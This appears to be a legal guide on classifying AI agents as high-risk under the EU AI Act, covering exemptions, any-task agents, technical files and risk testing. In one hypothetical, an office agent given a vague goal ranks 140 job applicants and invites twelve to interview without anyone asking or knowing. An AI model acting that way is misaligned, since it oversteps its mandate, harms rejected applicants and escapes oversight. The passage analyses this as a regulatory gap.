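A system with a purpose listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data-protection law. Processing counts as profiling if it is automated, uses personal data, and is done to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Processing by an AI system is always automated, so only the other two conditions need checking.

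The rule makes sense because the exceptions cover systems that organise material or check finished work, whereas profiling means judging a person. That judgement can influence a decision even if the system makes no recommendation.

Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or assessment. But the people profiled do not have to be the ones the decision is about. In the European Commission's example, a company uses AI to check whether its hiring decisions depart from earlier patterns. The third exception could cover this use, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk even if it never evaluates an applicant.

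An agent with memory could start profiling without any change to its code. For example, an agent that files loan applications is evaluating a person's behaviour if it also stores notes such as "often sends documents late, may be unreliable". The provider should check what the agent writes to memory as well as what it shows the user.

However, profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk. A sales agent profiles people when it predicts which customers will buy shoes, but selling shoes is not a listed use.

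### Linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose

Suppose a bank buys three agents from one provider to handle consumer loans. The first extracts figures from payslips, the second compares income with spending, and the third recommends whether to lend. The provider could argue that only the third is high-risk, because the first performs a narrow procedural task and the second a preparatory one.

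Paragraph 75 of the European Commission's draft rules out this argument. It treats several AI systems as a single system for classification if they are part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that coordinate through linked actions, as long as together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. All three loan agents would therefore be high-risk. The Commission's reason is that a provider could otherwise avoid the rules by dividing one system into parts that each look harmless.

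Under paragraph 76, purely procedural or preparatory parts can still be exempt if they are genuinely separable from the high-risk system and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. An agent that archives the signed loan contract would probably qualify, but the agent that reads payslips would not, because a misread salary could change the recommendation.

The rule has had some support. Horion, a practitioner quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls it "a particularly helpful signal" for agentic systems. But there are several possible objections:

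- **It has little basis in the text of Article 6(3).** The exceptions apply to "an AI system", and the article has no rule for combining systems. The Commission can reply that the Act classifies systems by purpose, and that the loan agents share one.
- **It may leave too little of the exceptions.** Recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a harmless procedural task. The payslip agent does exactly that, but loses its exemption because another agent uses the result. Much depends on how strictly authorities interpret "materially influence".
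- **It is difficult to apply when the agents come from different companies.** The developer of a general payslip reader may not know that a bank has connected it to a lending agent. Paragraph 75 refers to components configured for a listed use, which suggests that the purpose of whoever combines them matters most, but it does not say who the provider is.

The anti-circumvention argument seems to justify the rule where one provider designs and sells the whole set. It is weaker for independent developers, who have not split anything up.

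Paragraph 90 of the draft denies the exceptions to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", but does not repeat the condition that the whole must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, it could deny the archiving agent an exemption merely because that agent exchanges messages with other agents. Paragraph 90 refers readers to paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, but the correct reference is almost certainly paragraph 75. Paragraph 75's narrower wording makes more sense, because paragraph 76 would otherwise have little effect on agents.

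A provider of several linked agents should map the whole chain, from the first input to the decision, and classify the chain as a whole first. The provider can then consider whether any part can be treated separately.

### What an exempt provider must record and register

A provider that relies on an exception avoids the high-risk duties but still has two obligations. Article 6(4) requires it to document its assessment before release, and Article 49(2) requires it to register the system in the EU database. According to the European Commission's draft, the assessment should contain:

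- the intended purpose
- the reason the system would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III
- the exception that applies, and why
- the reason the system does not perform profiling

The provider must give this record to a market surveillance authority on request. If the authority disagrees, it can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can impose penalties for deliberate circumvention.

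The 2026 amendment kept both obligations but shortened the registration form by deleting points 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B. Those points had required a summary of the reasons for the exemption and a list of the member states where the system was available. The public entry still names the exception, but the explanation is now only in the provider's own record. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy an exempt system. A careful buyer should also ask the provider for the assessment itself.

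These duties apply only to systems whose purpose is listed in Annex III. A provider that decides its agent is outside the list altogether has nothing to register, so it has a reason to prefer that conclusion in a borderline case. It would still be sensible for the provider to keep a dated note of the listed uses it considered and why the agent's purpose does not include them. For the invoice agent, the provider could write that the agent pays suppliers' bills, does not assess anyone's ability to repay a debt, and has no access to credit records.

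## Agents offered for any task

Some providers sell agents for any task the user chooses, such as planning a holiday or comparing job applicants. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey (an assistant for lawyers) are automatically high-risk because someone could apply them to a use listed in Annex III.

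The Act has no specific rule on whether an agent offered for any task is high-risk. In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission bases the answer mainly on how the provider presents the system. The Commission would treat an agent as high-risk if its provider advertises it for everything and excludes no uses, but not merely because someone could use it for a high-risk purpose.

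### How paragraph 12 works

Suppose a company sells an office agent with the slogan "Give it a goal and it does the rest". The agent can read and send email, search the customer's files and fill in forms on websites. An authority that follows paragraph 12 would ask:

1. Does the provider present the agent as useful across many contexts and functions? The slogan does exactly that. If the provider sold the agent only for filing expense claims, the paragraph would not apply.
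2. Does the provider consistently limit the agent's application or exclude high-risk uses? If it does neither, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". The agent is then high-risk even if nobody at the company ever thought about recruitment.
3. If the provider does exclude high-risk uses, does the rest of its material promote them anyway? A ban on recruitment in the terms of service fails if the website features a customer who shortlists applicants with the agent.

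Evidence of an agent's intended purpose also includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which the Commission mentions in addition to the documents listed in Article 3(12). These can help or hurt the provider. A contractual limit on use counts in the provider's favour only if it is clear, concrete and consistent with the provider's other documents.

Under the paragraph's least clear sentence, a broad presentation makes a system high-risk "in particular" where the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Foreseeability is normally part of the definition of misuse, which the Commission places outside the intended purpose in paragraph 10. The two paragraphs are compatible if foreseeability is only supporting evidence. The broad presentation then brings a high-risk use such as recruitment within the intended purpose, and the agent's abilities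 confirm that customers could use it that way. On that reading, being capable of a high-risk use does not by itself make an agent high-risk.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that a general-purpose system will be high-risk unless its provider both limits the purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. This test is stricter than the draft, which requires only one of the two, so a provider that consistently limits its agent to writing software should not also need to exclude its use for asylum claims. DLA Piper's reading is closer to the draft. It describes a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, which the provider can rebut by taking clear and coherent steps.

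### Reading a provider's terms and product pages

A buyer can apply much of the test by reading what the provider publishes. The examples below are invented and don't cover the exceptions in Article 6(3).

| What the provider publishes | Likely result under paragraph 12 |
|---|---|
| The website offers help with "any task", and the terms contain no limits | High-risk |
| The website, manual and terms all describe an agent that writes and tests software | Not high-risk, because the provider has limited the application |
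| The terms exclude recruitment, but the product includes a template called "Rank my applicants" | High-risk, because the template promotes the excluded use |
| The website offers help with "any task", and the terms prohibit only "unlawful use" | High-risk, because recruiting with AI is generally lawful |
| The usage policy allows customers to make hiring decisions with the agent if a person reviews them | High-risk, because the provider permits recruitment on one condition |
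| The website, manual, terms and sales slides exclude the same named uses, and no example contradicts them | Probably not high-risk |

A policy that requires human review looks like a restriction, but the provider is still telling customers that they may recruit with the agent.

A specialised assistant may need fewer exclusions than its abilities suggest. An assistant for lawyers could probably draft a judgment, and Annex III covers AI that assists judges and dispute-resolution bodies. But Annex III does not list work that law firms do on behalf of their clients, so a provider that sells the assistant only to law firms for that work may not need to exclude judicial uses. That would change if the provider started showing the product to courts, or to lawyers who also sit as arbitrators.

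### Accepting, excluding or blocking high-risk uses

A provider that accepts high-risk status can sell to personnel departments, banks and schools, and those customers get a documented product. This makes sense for a provider that wants one or two of these markets, but it hardly works for an agent sold for everything. The provider would have to test and document every high-risk use that the purpose covers, because a good result in ranking shop assistants is no evidence that the agent can assess an asylum claim.

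Some agents cannot take this route. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider that wants to serve the recruitment market is therefore usually better off selling a separate recruitment agent, with its own tools and technical file, and excluding recruitment from the general agent's uses.

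Excluding high-risk uses in the documents is cheaper and leaves the product unchanged. The exclusion has to be concrete, however. "Not for high-risk uses under the AI Act" leaves a shop manager to work out what the Act covers. A better exclusion could begin like this:

> Do not use this agent to screen job applicants, evaluate employees, admit or grade students, judge whether a consumer can repay a loan, or price life or health insurance.

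A full version would cover the rest of Annex III, since leaving open one listed use is enough to make the agent high-risk. The provider must then exclude the same uses in its marketing, which means giving up some customers and removing popular examples. Doing so may save it some work later. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider normally has to help a customer who turns its agent into a high-risk system, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent in that way.

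Paragraph 12 does not require the provider to block excluded uses by technical means, but William Fry, an Irish law firm, warns that contractual exclusions without "coherent operational substance" will not protect providers. A technical block is good evidence that the provider means what it wrote. It also makes the excluded use less feasible, which the Commission treats as relevant.

A permitted request and an excluded one can look the same. An applicant who wants comments on her own CV and a recruiter who wants an assessment of it may send the agent almost identical text. If the provider treats both requests alike, it either turns away the applicant or lets the recruiter through. Restricting tools and workflows is usually more reliable than filtering words. The provider can leave out connections to recruitment software and credit registers, and make the agent stop when someone uploads forty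 CVs and asks for the best five.

BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a paper from the trade association for business software companies, objects that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. That is true, but the objection is weak because paragraph 12 only calls for providers to limit or exclude such uses in their materials. Most providers of any-task agents should probably exclude high-risk uses consistently in those materials and block the most obvious routes to them, without overstating what the blocks prevent. A journalist could easily disprove a claim that nobody can recruit with the agent, which would embarrass the provider.

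### Who sets the purpose of a multi-purpose tool

The dispute over paragraph 12 is largely about whether the vendor or the employer has the provider's duties when an employer screens applicants with a general agent. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on those duties. But if the vendor's broad presentation of the agent already covered recruitment, the employer has not changed its purpose. The employer is then an ordinary deployer, and the vendor should have had a technical file before release.

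DLA Piper argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its specific use and so defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense". This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended by the provider. The user's intention counts only if the user becomes a provider under Article 25, which depends on what the original provider had presented. The firm also reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the regulatory burden. Paragraph 14 supports this for third parties that change a system's purpose, but paragraph 12 puts the burden on the original provider.

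BSA, a software industry association, takes the argument further in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), its response to the Commission. It proposes that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a downstream company should count as a change of purpose, which would make that company responsible. BSA points out that vendors often cannot see or control what their customers do. It also argues that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together effectively eliminate the category of general-purpose systems.

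The Act partly supports BSA's position. Article 25(1)(c) mentions general-purpose systems that are not classified as high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. The draft still allows for them, though, if their providers consistently exclude high-risk uses. BSA's own rule would go too far, because a vendor could advertise its agent to recruiters and every recruiter who accepted the offer would become the provider.

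BSA also suggests that a general-purpose system should not be classified as high-risk if its vendor clearly presents it as not specifically designed for high-risk uses. That statement is much weaker than an exclusion, because a vendor can make it without advising customers against those uses.

In its September paper, BSA asks the Commission to delete the wording about feasible and foreseeable uses, because it turns a test of purpose into a test of capability. Deleting it would make the draft clearer but would probably change few classifications, since the sentence before it already makes a broadly presented system high-risk if the provider sets no limits. The examples of sufficient contractual limits that BSA requested earlier would help providers more. Paragraph 12 gives no example of an exclusion that works, so a provider has to guess how prominent its own exclusion must be.

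Making users responsible also has drawbacks. Daniel Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written for the Brussels think tank CERRE, considers a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Staff in the personnel department still rank candidates themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. If such use counted as changing the assistant's purpose, many ordinary employers would become providers of software they did not build. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, the civil society group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe asked the Commission to specify when deployers who change a system's purpose take on a provider's responsibilities.

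The analysis by Gardhouse and colleagues builds on *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report that Oueslati co-wrote for The Future Society. They consider it unsettled whether authorities may look past the stated purpose to how people actually deploy an agent. They welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity", but the draft answers only part of this question. It allows an authority to look past a disclaimer to the provider's whole presentation, but does not cover cases where the presentation is faultless and customers ignore it.

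Suppose a vendor excludes recruitment in all its materials, but learns from its usage statistics that a fifth of its customers rank job applicants anyway. Under Article 3(12), recruitment is still outside the intended purpose. That would change if the vendor's sales staff started quoting those customers as references, or if the vendor built and advertised a feature for them. Even if it did neither, an authority might reasonably ask why it didn't enforce the exclusion once it knew how many customers were ignoring it.

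The Commission has the better argument where a provider advertises an agent for any task. In ordinary language "any task" includes recruitment, so the provider has specified that use. The Commission's case is weaker where a provider uses a vague description, such as "an assistant for busy teams". Article 3(12) refers to "the specific context and conditions of use", and such a description specifies neither. A court could decide that a provider has not specified a use it never mentions, and non-binding guidelines could not override that decision.

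The final guidelines may resolve some of this, perhaps by the end of 2026. However, *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, states that there is no formal timetable for adoption, though it still gives the original June deadline for comments. Until then, a provider that relies on vagueness is taking a risk that a few clear sentences could greatly reduce.

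### When an agent enters a high-risk activity on its own

In the cases so far, either the provider chose the high-risk use in its marketing or the customer chose it in its instructions. CERRE raises a case in which nobody chooses it. A provider adds planning and tool use to a general-purpose system, a company connects it to its internal systems, and the agent begins a high-risk activity as part of a wider goal.

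For example, a retailer could tell its office agent to get a new shop in Lyon ready to open by March. The agent works out that the shop needs six sales assistants. It finds 140 applications in a shared mailbox, ranks them and invites twelve people to interview. Nobody at the retailer asked it to screen applicants or knows that it did.

According to CERRE, Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to such a system, because its effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour and not from a deliberate choice to deploy it for that purpose. The definition of intended purpose has the same limitation, since it covers the use that the provider intends, and a plan that the agent makes during a task is not its provider's intention. The Commission's rule on linked agents does not solve this problem, because it also requires an intended high-risk purpose.

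The definition can still cover the Lyon case indirectly, through what the vendor told its customers. If the vendor advertised the agent with "Give it a goal and it does the rest", it offered to let the agent choose the means. Hiring people is a predictable means to many business goals, so under paragraph 12 the agent would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale. A provider that advertises its agent's autonomy is also offering it for a wide range of uses.

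If the vendor instead excluded recruitment in every document, the ranking is outside the intended purpose. It may be reasonably foreseeable misuse, because managers predictably give vague instructions. However, the definition of such misuse mentions human behaviour and interaction with other systems, but not a system's own choices. Calling the ranking misuse would also have little effect, because only providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of misuse under the Act's risk-management rules, and this agent is not high-risk.

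The retailer has not changed the agent's purpose in any ordinary sense either, since it only asked for help with opening a shop. But if a manager reads the log in February and lets the agent choose staff for the next shop too, the retailer has decided to recruit with it and is in the same position as any other customer who repurposes a system. The gap therefore lasts until somebody finds out, which could take a long time if nobody reads the logs. Meanwhile, the 128 applicants who received no invitation have only data-protection and discrimination law to protect them, without the Act's high-risk requirements.

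If legislators closed the gap by defining an agent's purpose as whatever it actually does, providers would still have to classify the agent before release, when it has not yet done anything for a customer. The agent could then become high-risk halfway through a task, without anyone having tested or documented it for that use. CERRE asks for guidance rather than proposing a rule. It wants to know whether Article 25(1)(c) can accommodate purposes that emerge in this way, and how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the company in whose environment it acts. There are good reasons to involve both, since the vendor can build in a stop, and the retailer chose the goal and gave the agent access to the mailbox.

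For now, a provider can address this problem better through the agent's design than through its statement of purpose. The provider can withhold access to job applications, for example, so that the agent cannot rank them. If the agent needs a tool that could lead it into a listed use, the provider can add a stopping condition that makes it hand over to a person before evaluating or rejecting anyone. The manager in Lyon would then receive a message that the shop needs six people and that 140 applications are waiting for someone to read them.

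## Putting together the technical file and the instructions for use

A provider of a high-risk agent must write two documents before release. Article 11 requires a technical file for the authorities and any outside body that assesses the system. Article 13 requires instructions for use, which go to the deployer. The provider does not have to publish the file but must keep it up to date and make it clear enough for an inspector to check whether the agent meets the Act's requirements. The instructions are part of the file, so a provider that changes one document has to check the other.

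The examples below use a hypothetical agent that a software company sells to banks. It reads a consumer's payslips and bank statements, queries a credit register and advises a loan officer whether to grant a loan of up to €20,000. The agent is high-risk because it evaluates people's creditworthiness.

Annex IV sets out the minimum contents of the file in nine points. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much work this involves. With staff from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, the researchers turned Annex IV and Articles 9 to 15 into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for a hypothetical hiring system built on another company's model. They have not yet measured how well the checklist works.

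### The general description

Point 1 of Annex IV starts with the intended purpose, the provider's name and the version of the system. The provider should copy its statement of purpose here word for word, because an inspector will judge the later entries against it. The rest covers the forms in which the provider supplies the system, the hardware and software it needs, the user interface and the instructions. Annex IV requires each item only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so the loan agent's provider can skip the photographs that a physical product would need.

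For agents, the most important part is point 1(b), on how the system interacts "or can be used to interact" with outside hardware and software, including other AI systems. This wording also covers connections that the provider made possible but did not build. The loan agent's entry would list the credit register and the bank's document store. It should also list the bank's customer chatbot if the chatbot can send the agent messages.

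The provider also has to decide which components are part of its system, since Annex IV requires much more detail about those than about outside software. It should not treat the payslip reader as outside software just to shorten the file.

### Design, data and testing

Point 2 is the longest. The left column below condenses the text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

| Required by point 2 | Possible entry for the loan agent |
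|---|---|
| (a) Development steps, including the use of other companies' models and tools | The model's supplier and version; the instructions, tools and checks that the provider added; a note that it did not retrain the model |
| (b) General logic, design choices, assumptions, what the system optimises for, expected output | The agent compares income with spending and debts, then recommends "grant", "refuse" or "unclear" with reasons. It assumes a regular salary, so self-employed applicants go directly to staff |
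| (c) Architecture and computing resources | A diagram of the model, tools, memory and approval steps, with the data that passes between them |
| (d) Data, where relevant | What the supplier discloses about training data; the origin and make-up of the provider's test cases |
| (e) Assessment of human oversight | Why the officer sees the applicant's figures before the recommendation |
| (f) Pre-determined changes | A quarterly adjustment of the risk threshold, learned from repaid and unpaid loans, within fixed limits |
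| (g) Testing, including possible discrimination | Test data, metrics and logs, with dated and signed reports |
| (h) Cybersecurity | Text in a payslip cannot trigger a tool; the agent can read the credit register but not change it |

A language model has no written formula for creditworthiness, which makes the assumptions in (b) hard to document. Punzi and colleagues suggest keeping the prompt templates and running ablation tests, in which testers remove one detail from a CV and see whether the score changes. The loan agent's provider could do the same with an applicant's postcode. If the score is lower with the postcode than without it, the agent is using information the provider never meant it to use.

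Standard diagrams can leave out much of what matters in (c). *Describing Agentic AI Systems with C4* (2026) finds that common methods for documenting software architecture, such as C4 and arc42, don't prescribe entries for agent roles, tool access or memory, so a provider that uses one has to add them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) recommends linking each design specification to the risks and legal requirements behind it. An inspector could then see, for example, that self-employed applicants are referred to staff because the agent misjudged irregular income in tests.

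The provider of an agent built on a bought model often has no training data to describe under (d). Punzi and colleagues ask about the test data instead, apparently because the company in their scenario does not train or fine-tune the model. Under Article 10(6), the data-quality rules apply only to test data if the developer uses no techniques that involve training a model. It is debatable whether this covers an agent built on a model that someone else trained, so the provider should still include whatever it can learn about the training data in the technical file.

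### Capabilities, oversight and performance metrics

Point 3 covers what the system can and cannot do, its expected accuracy for its intended purpose, and its accuracy for particular groups of people. It also covers foreseeable side effects, human oversight and the input the system needs. The loan agent's provider might report that the agent is less accurate for applicants with two part-time jobs and that it needs three months of bank statements.

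The oversight entry should explain what the loan officer can do and the effect of each action. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system "in a safe state". This is simple for a chatbot, but an agent might already have queried the register or drafted a letter to the applicant. The provider should therefore record, for each stage, what the agent leaves behind if someone stops it there.

Under point 4, the provider explains why its performance metrics suit the system. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 loan applicants would fail to repay. An agent that recommends every loan would be 95% accurate but would not help the bank identify those 50 applicants. The provider should report separately how many borrowers the agent recommends who then fail to repay, and how many reliable applicants it rejects.

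The figures should also cover complete runs. If an agent takes five steps, gets each one right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, only about 90% of its runs will be free of errors (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904, assuming independent errors).

### Risks, changes, standards and monitoring

Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system, and point 6 requires a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime. For an agent, the description of changes should be a dated log that also covers changes to prompts, tools and models, since any of these can alter the agent's behaviour even when the provider's own code stays the same.

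Developers may neglect such a log if they see it as paperwork. For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) held a workshop at a start-up, where about ten people in development and related roles assessed 14 requirements drawn from the Act. The staff prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and saw those that mainly served verification as box-ticking. The evidence comes from one small company where Jarvers was the AI governance officer, but it is still a good reason to generate the log automatically from the tools developers already use.

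Point 7 requires a list of the harmonised standards the provider applied. A provider that applied none must describe in detail its own solutions for meeting the Act's requirements. The main standards were still drafts when Nannini and colleagues reviewed them in April, so early files will probably need these longer descriptions. A certificate under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is not a substitute, because it covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act sets requirements for each system.

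Point 8 is a copy of the declaration of conformity. Point 9 describes how the provider will evaluate the system after release and includes the monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

The plan, like the tests, depends on the purpose. A bank can see which approved borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The loan agent's plan therefore needs a separate check for wrongful refusals, such as having a second officer review a sample of refused applications without seeing the agent's recommendation.

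### Entries that are hard to write for an agent

When an agent runs on another company's hosted model, the supplier may update the model without changing its name. The agent's provider also knows little about how the supplier built it. Punzi and colleagues point out that model suppliers must give the authorities a detailed account of design and training under Annex XI, but must give companies that build on the model only the high-level information in Annex XII. The voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models largely keeps this division.

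The provider can ask for more in the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires, and it can complain to the Commission's AI Office if the supplier breaks the Act's rules. Its own tests of the complete agent can fill part of the gap, since accuracy at judging loans is a property of the agent and not of the model alone. Tests cannot reveal where the training data came from, however. The provider should record what it asked for and did not get:

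> The agent uses the model version dated 12 March 2027 and rejects all others. The supplier must give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. We asked for error rates on Estonian payslips and did not receive them. Our own results are in test report 14.

**Tool lists that change.** Even if the provider fixes the list before release, the owner of a tool can change what it does while keeping its name. The entry should therefore record versions as well as names, and explain how the software blocks unlisted tools:

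> The agent can call the four tools in Annex D, which lists their versions, owners and permissions. The software gateway blocks all other tools. Every night the gateway compares the live permissions with Annex D and stops the agent if they differ.

**System prompts.** These are the standing instructions that the provider gives the model. Annex IV does not mention them, but they belong under point 2(b) because they contain much of the agent's logic. A small change of wording can alter many recommendations, so the provider should treat prompts like code:

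> Annex E contains the full text of prompt version 3.2, its test report and the reason for each change since version 3.1. Banks can edit only the greeting.

**Memory.** Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent's memory should be bounded, auditable and erasable, partly because stored information can change later behaviour. They also cite the Spanish data protection authority, which wants memory separated between users and between purposes, with strict retention periods. The provider cannot list the contents of a memory in advance, but it can document the rules:

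> The agent stores figures from an application until the officer decides, then deletes them. It carries nothing over to other applicants and cannot write free-text notes. Each month, we rerun the same 200 applications and investigate any recommendation that changes.

**Sub-agents from other suppliers.** A sub-agent is an agent to which the main agent gives part of its task. It may have its own model, prompt and tools, none of which the provider can see. The entry should cover at least what goes in, what comes out and what the sub-agent may do:

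> Version 5.1 of another company's sub-agent checks whether payslips are genuine. It receives the payslip but not the applicant's bank statements and returns "genuine", "doubtful" or "unreadable". It cannot contact anyone or call our other tools. If it fails or its version changes, staff check the payslips. Annex F contains the contract and our tests.

If the supplier will not agree to fixed versions or to tests, the provider is probably better off with a simpler tool that it can describe.

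### The instructions for use

Article 13 requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The provider can make them both concise and complete by giving the main limits on one page and the details afterwards. The limits come first because a loan officer needs them every day, while the bank's IT department may need the hardware requirements only once.

| What the deployer must learn | Possible wording for the loan agent |
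|---|---|
| Intended purpose | "For salaried consumers who apply for loans of up to €20,000. Not for mortgages or business loans." |
| Tested and expected accuracy, and what can reduce it | "In tests, the agent recommended refusal for 6 of every 100 applicants who later repaid. Expect more errors with photographed payslips." |
| Foreseeable risks, including those from misuse | "Officers may accept recommendations without reading the file, especially late in the day." |
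| Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | "The agent wrongly recommends refusal more often for applicants with two part-time jobs." |
| How to interpret the output | "'Unclear' means that documents conflict. It is not a mild refusal." |
| Human oversight | "The officer must record her own view before opening the recommendation. The red button stops the agent and deletes unsent letters." |
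| Pre-determined changes | "The risk threshold may move by up to two points each quarter. We will send you the new error rates first." |
| Resources, lifetime, maintenance and logs | "We support this version until June 2030. Export the logs monthly from the audit page." |

The bank needs to know about pre-determined changes in advance so that it doesn't mistake them for faults. Whether such a change requires a new assessment is a separate question.

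The instructions also matter to the applicant. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank that receives only a score from the agent cannot explain either well. The provider should therefore describe in the instructions how an officer can find the figures and documents behind a recommendation.

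### Keeping the file for ten years

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file available to national authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The same period applies to the declaration of conformity, the quality management documents and any decisions by outside assessors. Financial institutions keep the file with the records that financial law already requires. Each member state decides how files stay available if a provider in its territory goes bankrupt or closes.

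The minimum retention period for automatically generated logs is only six months. If the provider cites particular runs as evidence, it should copy their logs into the technical file before they are deleted.

The model supplier will probably withdraw the model long before the ten years end, and nobody will then be able to repeat the tests. The provider should therefore save the test inputs, complete outputs and settings as well as the final scores. Article 18 has no special rule for software that changes every few weeks, so a cautious provider will keep each version's file for ten years from that version's release.

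### The simplified form for smaller companies

The original Act already provided for a simpler way for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, to supply the information in Annex IV. The amending regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends this to small mid-caps, which are companies too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 employees. Both groups must also meet limits on turnover or assets.

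The amended Article 11(1) simplifies how these companies present the information but does not remove any of Annex IV's nine points. A company that chooses the simplified route must use the Commission's form, and outside assessors must accept it. The Commission had apparently not published the form by early December 2026, and Article 11 sets no deadline for doing so. Until the form is available, a small provider should prepare an ordinary file in the order of Annex IV, so that it can transfer the entries later.

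Under the amendment, SMEs without partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, as Article 63 provides, but small mid-caps may not. A software company with 400 employees could therefore use the short form for its technical file but could not simplify its quality management system under Article 63.

### How well developers document agents now

Only the companies and authorities can see the technical files, and most high-risk duties have not started yet, so the best available evidence is about what developers publish. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They searched public documents, websites, demonstrations and papers for 45 pieces of information about each agent, but did not test the agents' behaviour. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries.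 Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). They found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%). The gaps were largest for enterprise agents (66%) and smallest for chat agents (44%).

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The developer documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
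| The developer publishes results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| The researchers found no documented guardrails | 9 |
| The developer publishes a safety report (system card) on the agent itself, not just the model | 4 |
| The developer discloses no results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| The researchers found no information on outside testing | 23 |

The count of four system cards is slightly uncertain, because a case study in the same paper mentions only two.

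Other results show how common hard-to-document features are. Twenty agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, which makes it easier for their tool lists to grow. Nine let customers choose between models from different suppliers. A provider that allows this choice in a high-risk agent would have to test and document every model it offers.

These figures measure only public disclosure, and a developer could have an excellent technical file that it keeps confidential. The Index also excludes specialised agents, so it provides little information about products sold only for recruitment or credit decisions, which are among the most likely to be high-risk. The figures are more relevant to a company that wants to build a high-risk system on one of the general agents in the Index. That company will often have to obtain safety information by contract because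 the agent's developer has not published it.

The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information on capabilities but little on safety. The two editions used different selection criteria and questions, so comparing them cannot show whether documentation has improved.

### Signs that a file is inadequate

- The file identifies the model only by a brand name, with no version or date.
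- The accuracy figures come from the model supplier's benchmarks, and nobody tested the complete agent.
- The test reports are unsigned, or older than the current prompt.
- The architecture diagram has no memory in it, but the agent remembers earlier cases.
- The entry for a sub-agent consists of a link to its supplier's website.
- The instructions give the bank a better error rate than the test reports support.
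- The provider's release notes mention six updates, while the change log in the file is empty.

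## Assessing risks and testing against the stated purpose

A provider can complete the risk and test entries in its technical file only after it has assessed the system's risks and tested it. Article 8 requires a high-risk system to meet the Act's requirements, taking into account its intended purpose and the state of the art. This section continues with the example of the loan agent, which reads payslips and bank statements and advises an officer on loans of up to €20,000.

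### What the purpose determines

The middle column condenses the articles in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

| Article | How the purpose sets the standard | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in the intended use, and also evaluates risks from foreseeable misuse | A misread payslip costs a reliable applicant the loan; an officer accepts recommendations unread |
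| 10, data | Data must represent the people whom the system will assess and reflect the setting of its use | Payslips from every country where banks will use the agent |
| 14, human oversight | Oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context | An officer decides every loan; an agent that sent refusals itself would need a check before they went out |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | All three must be at an appropriate level throughout the system's lifecycle | The accuracy figures cover salaried applicants, because the agent is not for anyone else |

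Article 9 probably requires providers to address the risks of misuse as well as evaluate them, although the wording of Article 9(2) leaves some doubt. Point (b) requires the provider to evaluate misuse risks, but point (d) requires measures only against the risks identified under point (a), which covers the intended use. However, Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of Article 9(2).

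Article 9(5) also sets the order in which the provider must address risks. The provider must first reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and finally inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer. If the loan agent sometimes confuses gross and net salary, the provider should first fix how it reads payslips. A check against the salary payments on the bank statement comes second, and a warning in the instructions comes last.

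### Setting thresholds before the tests

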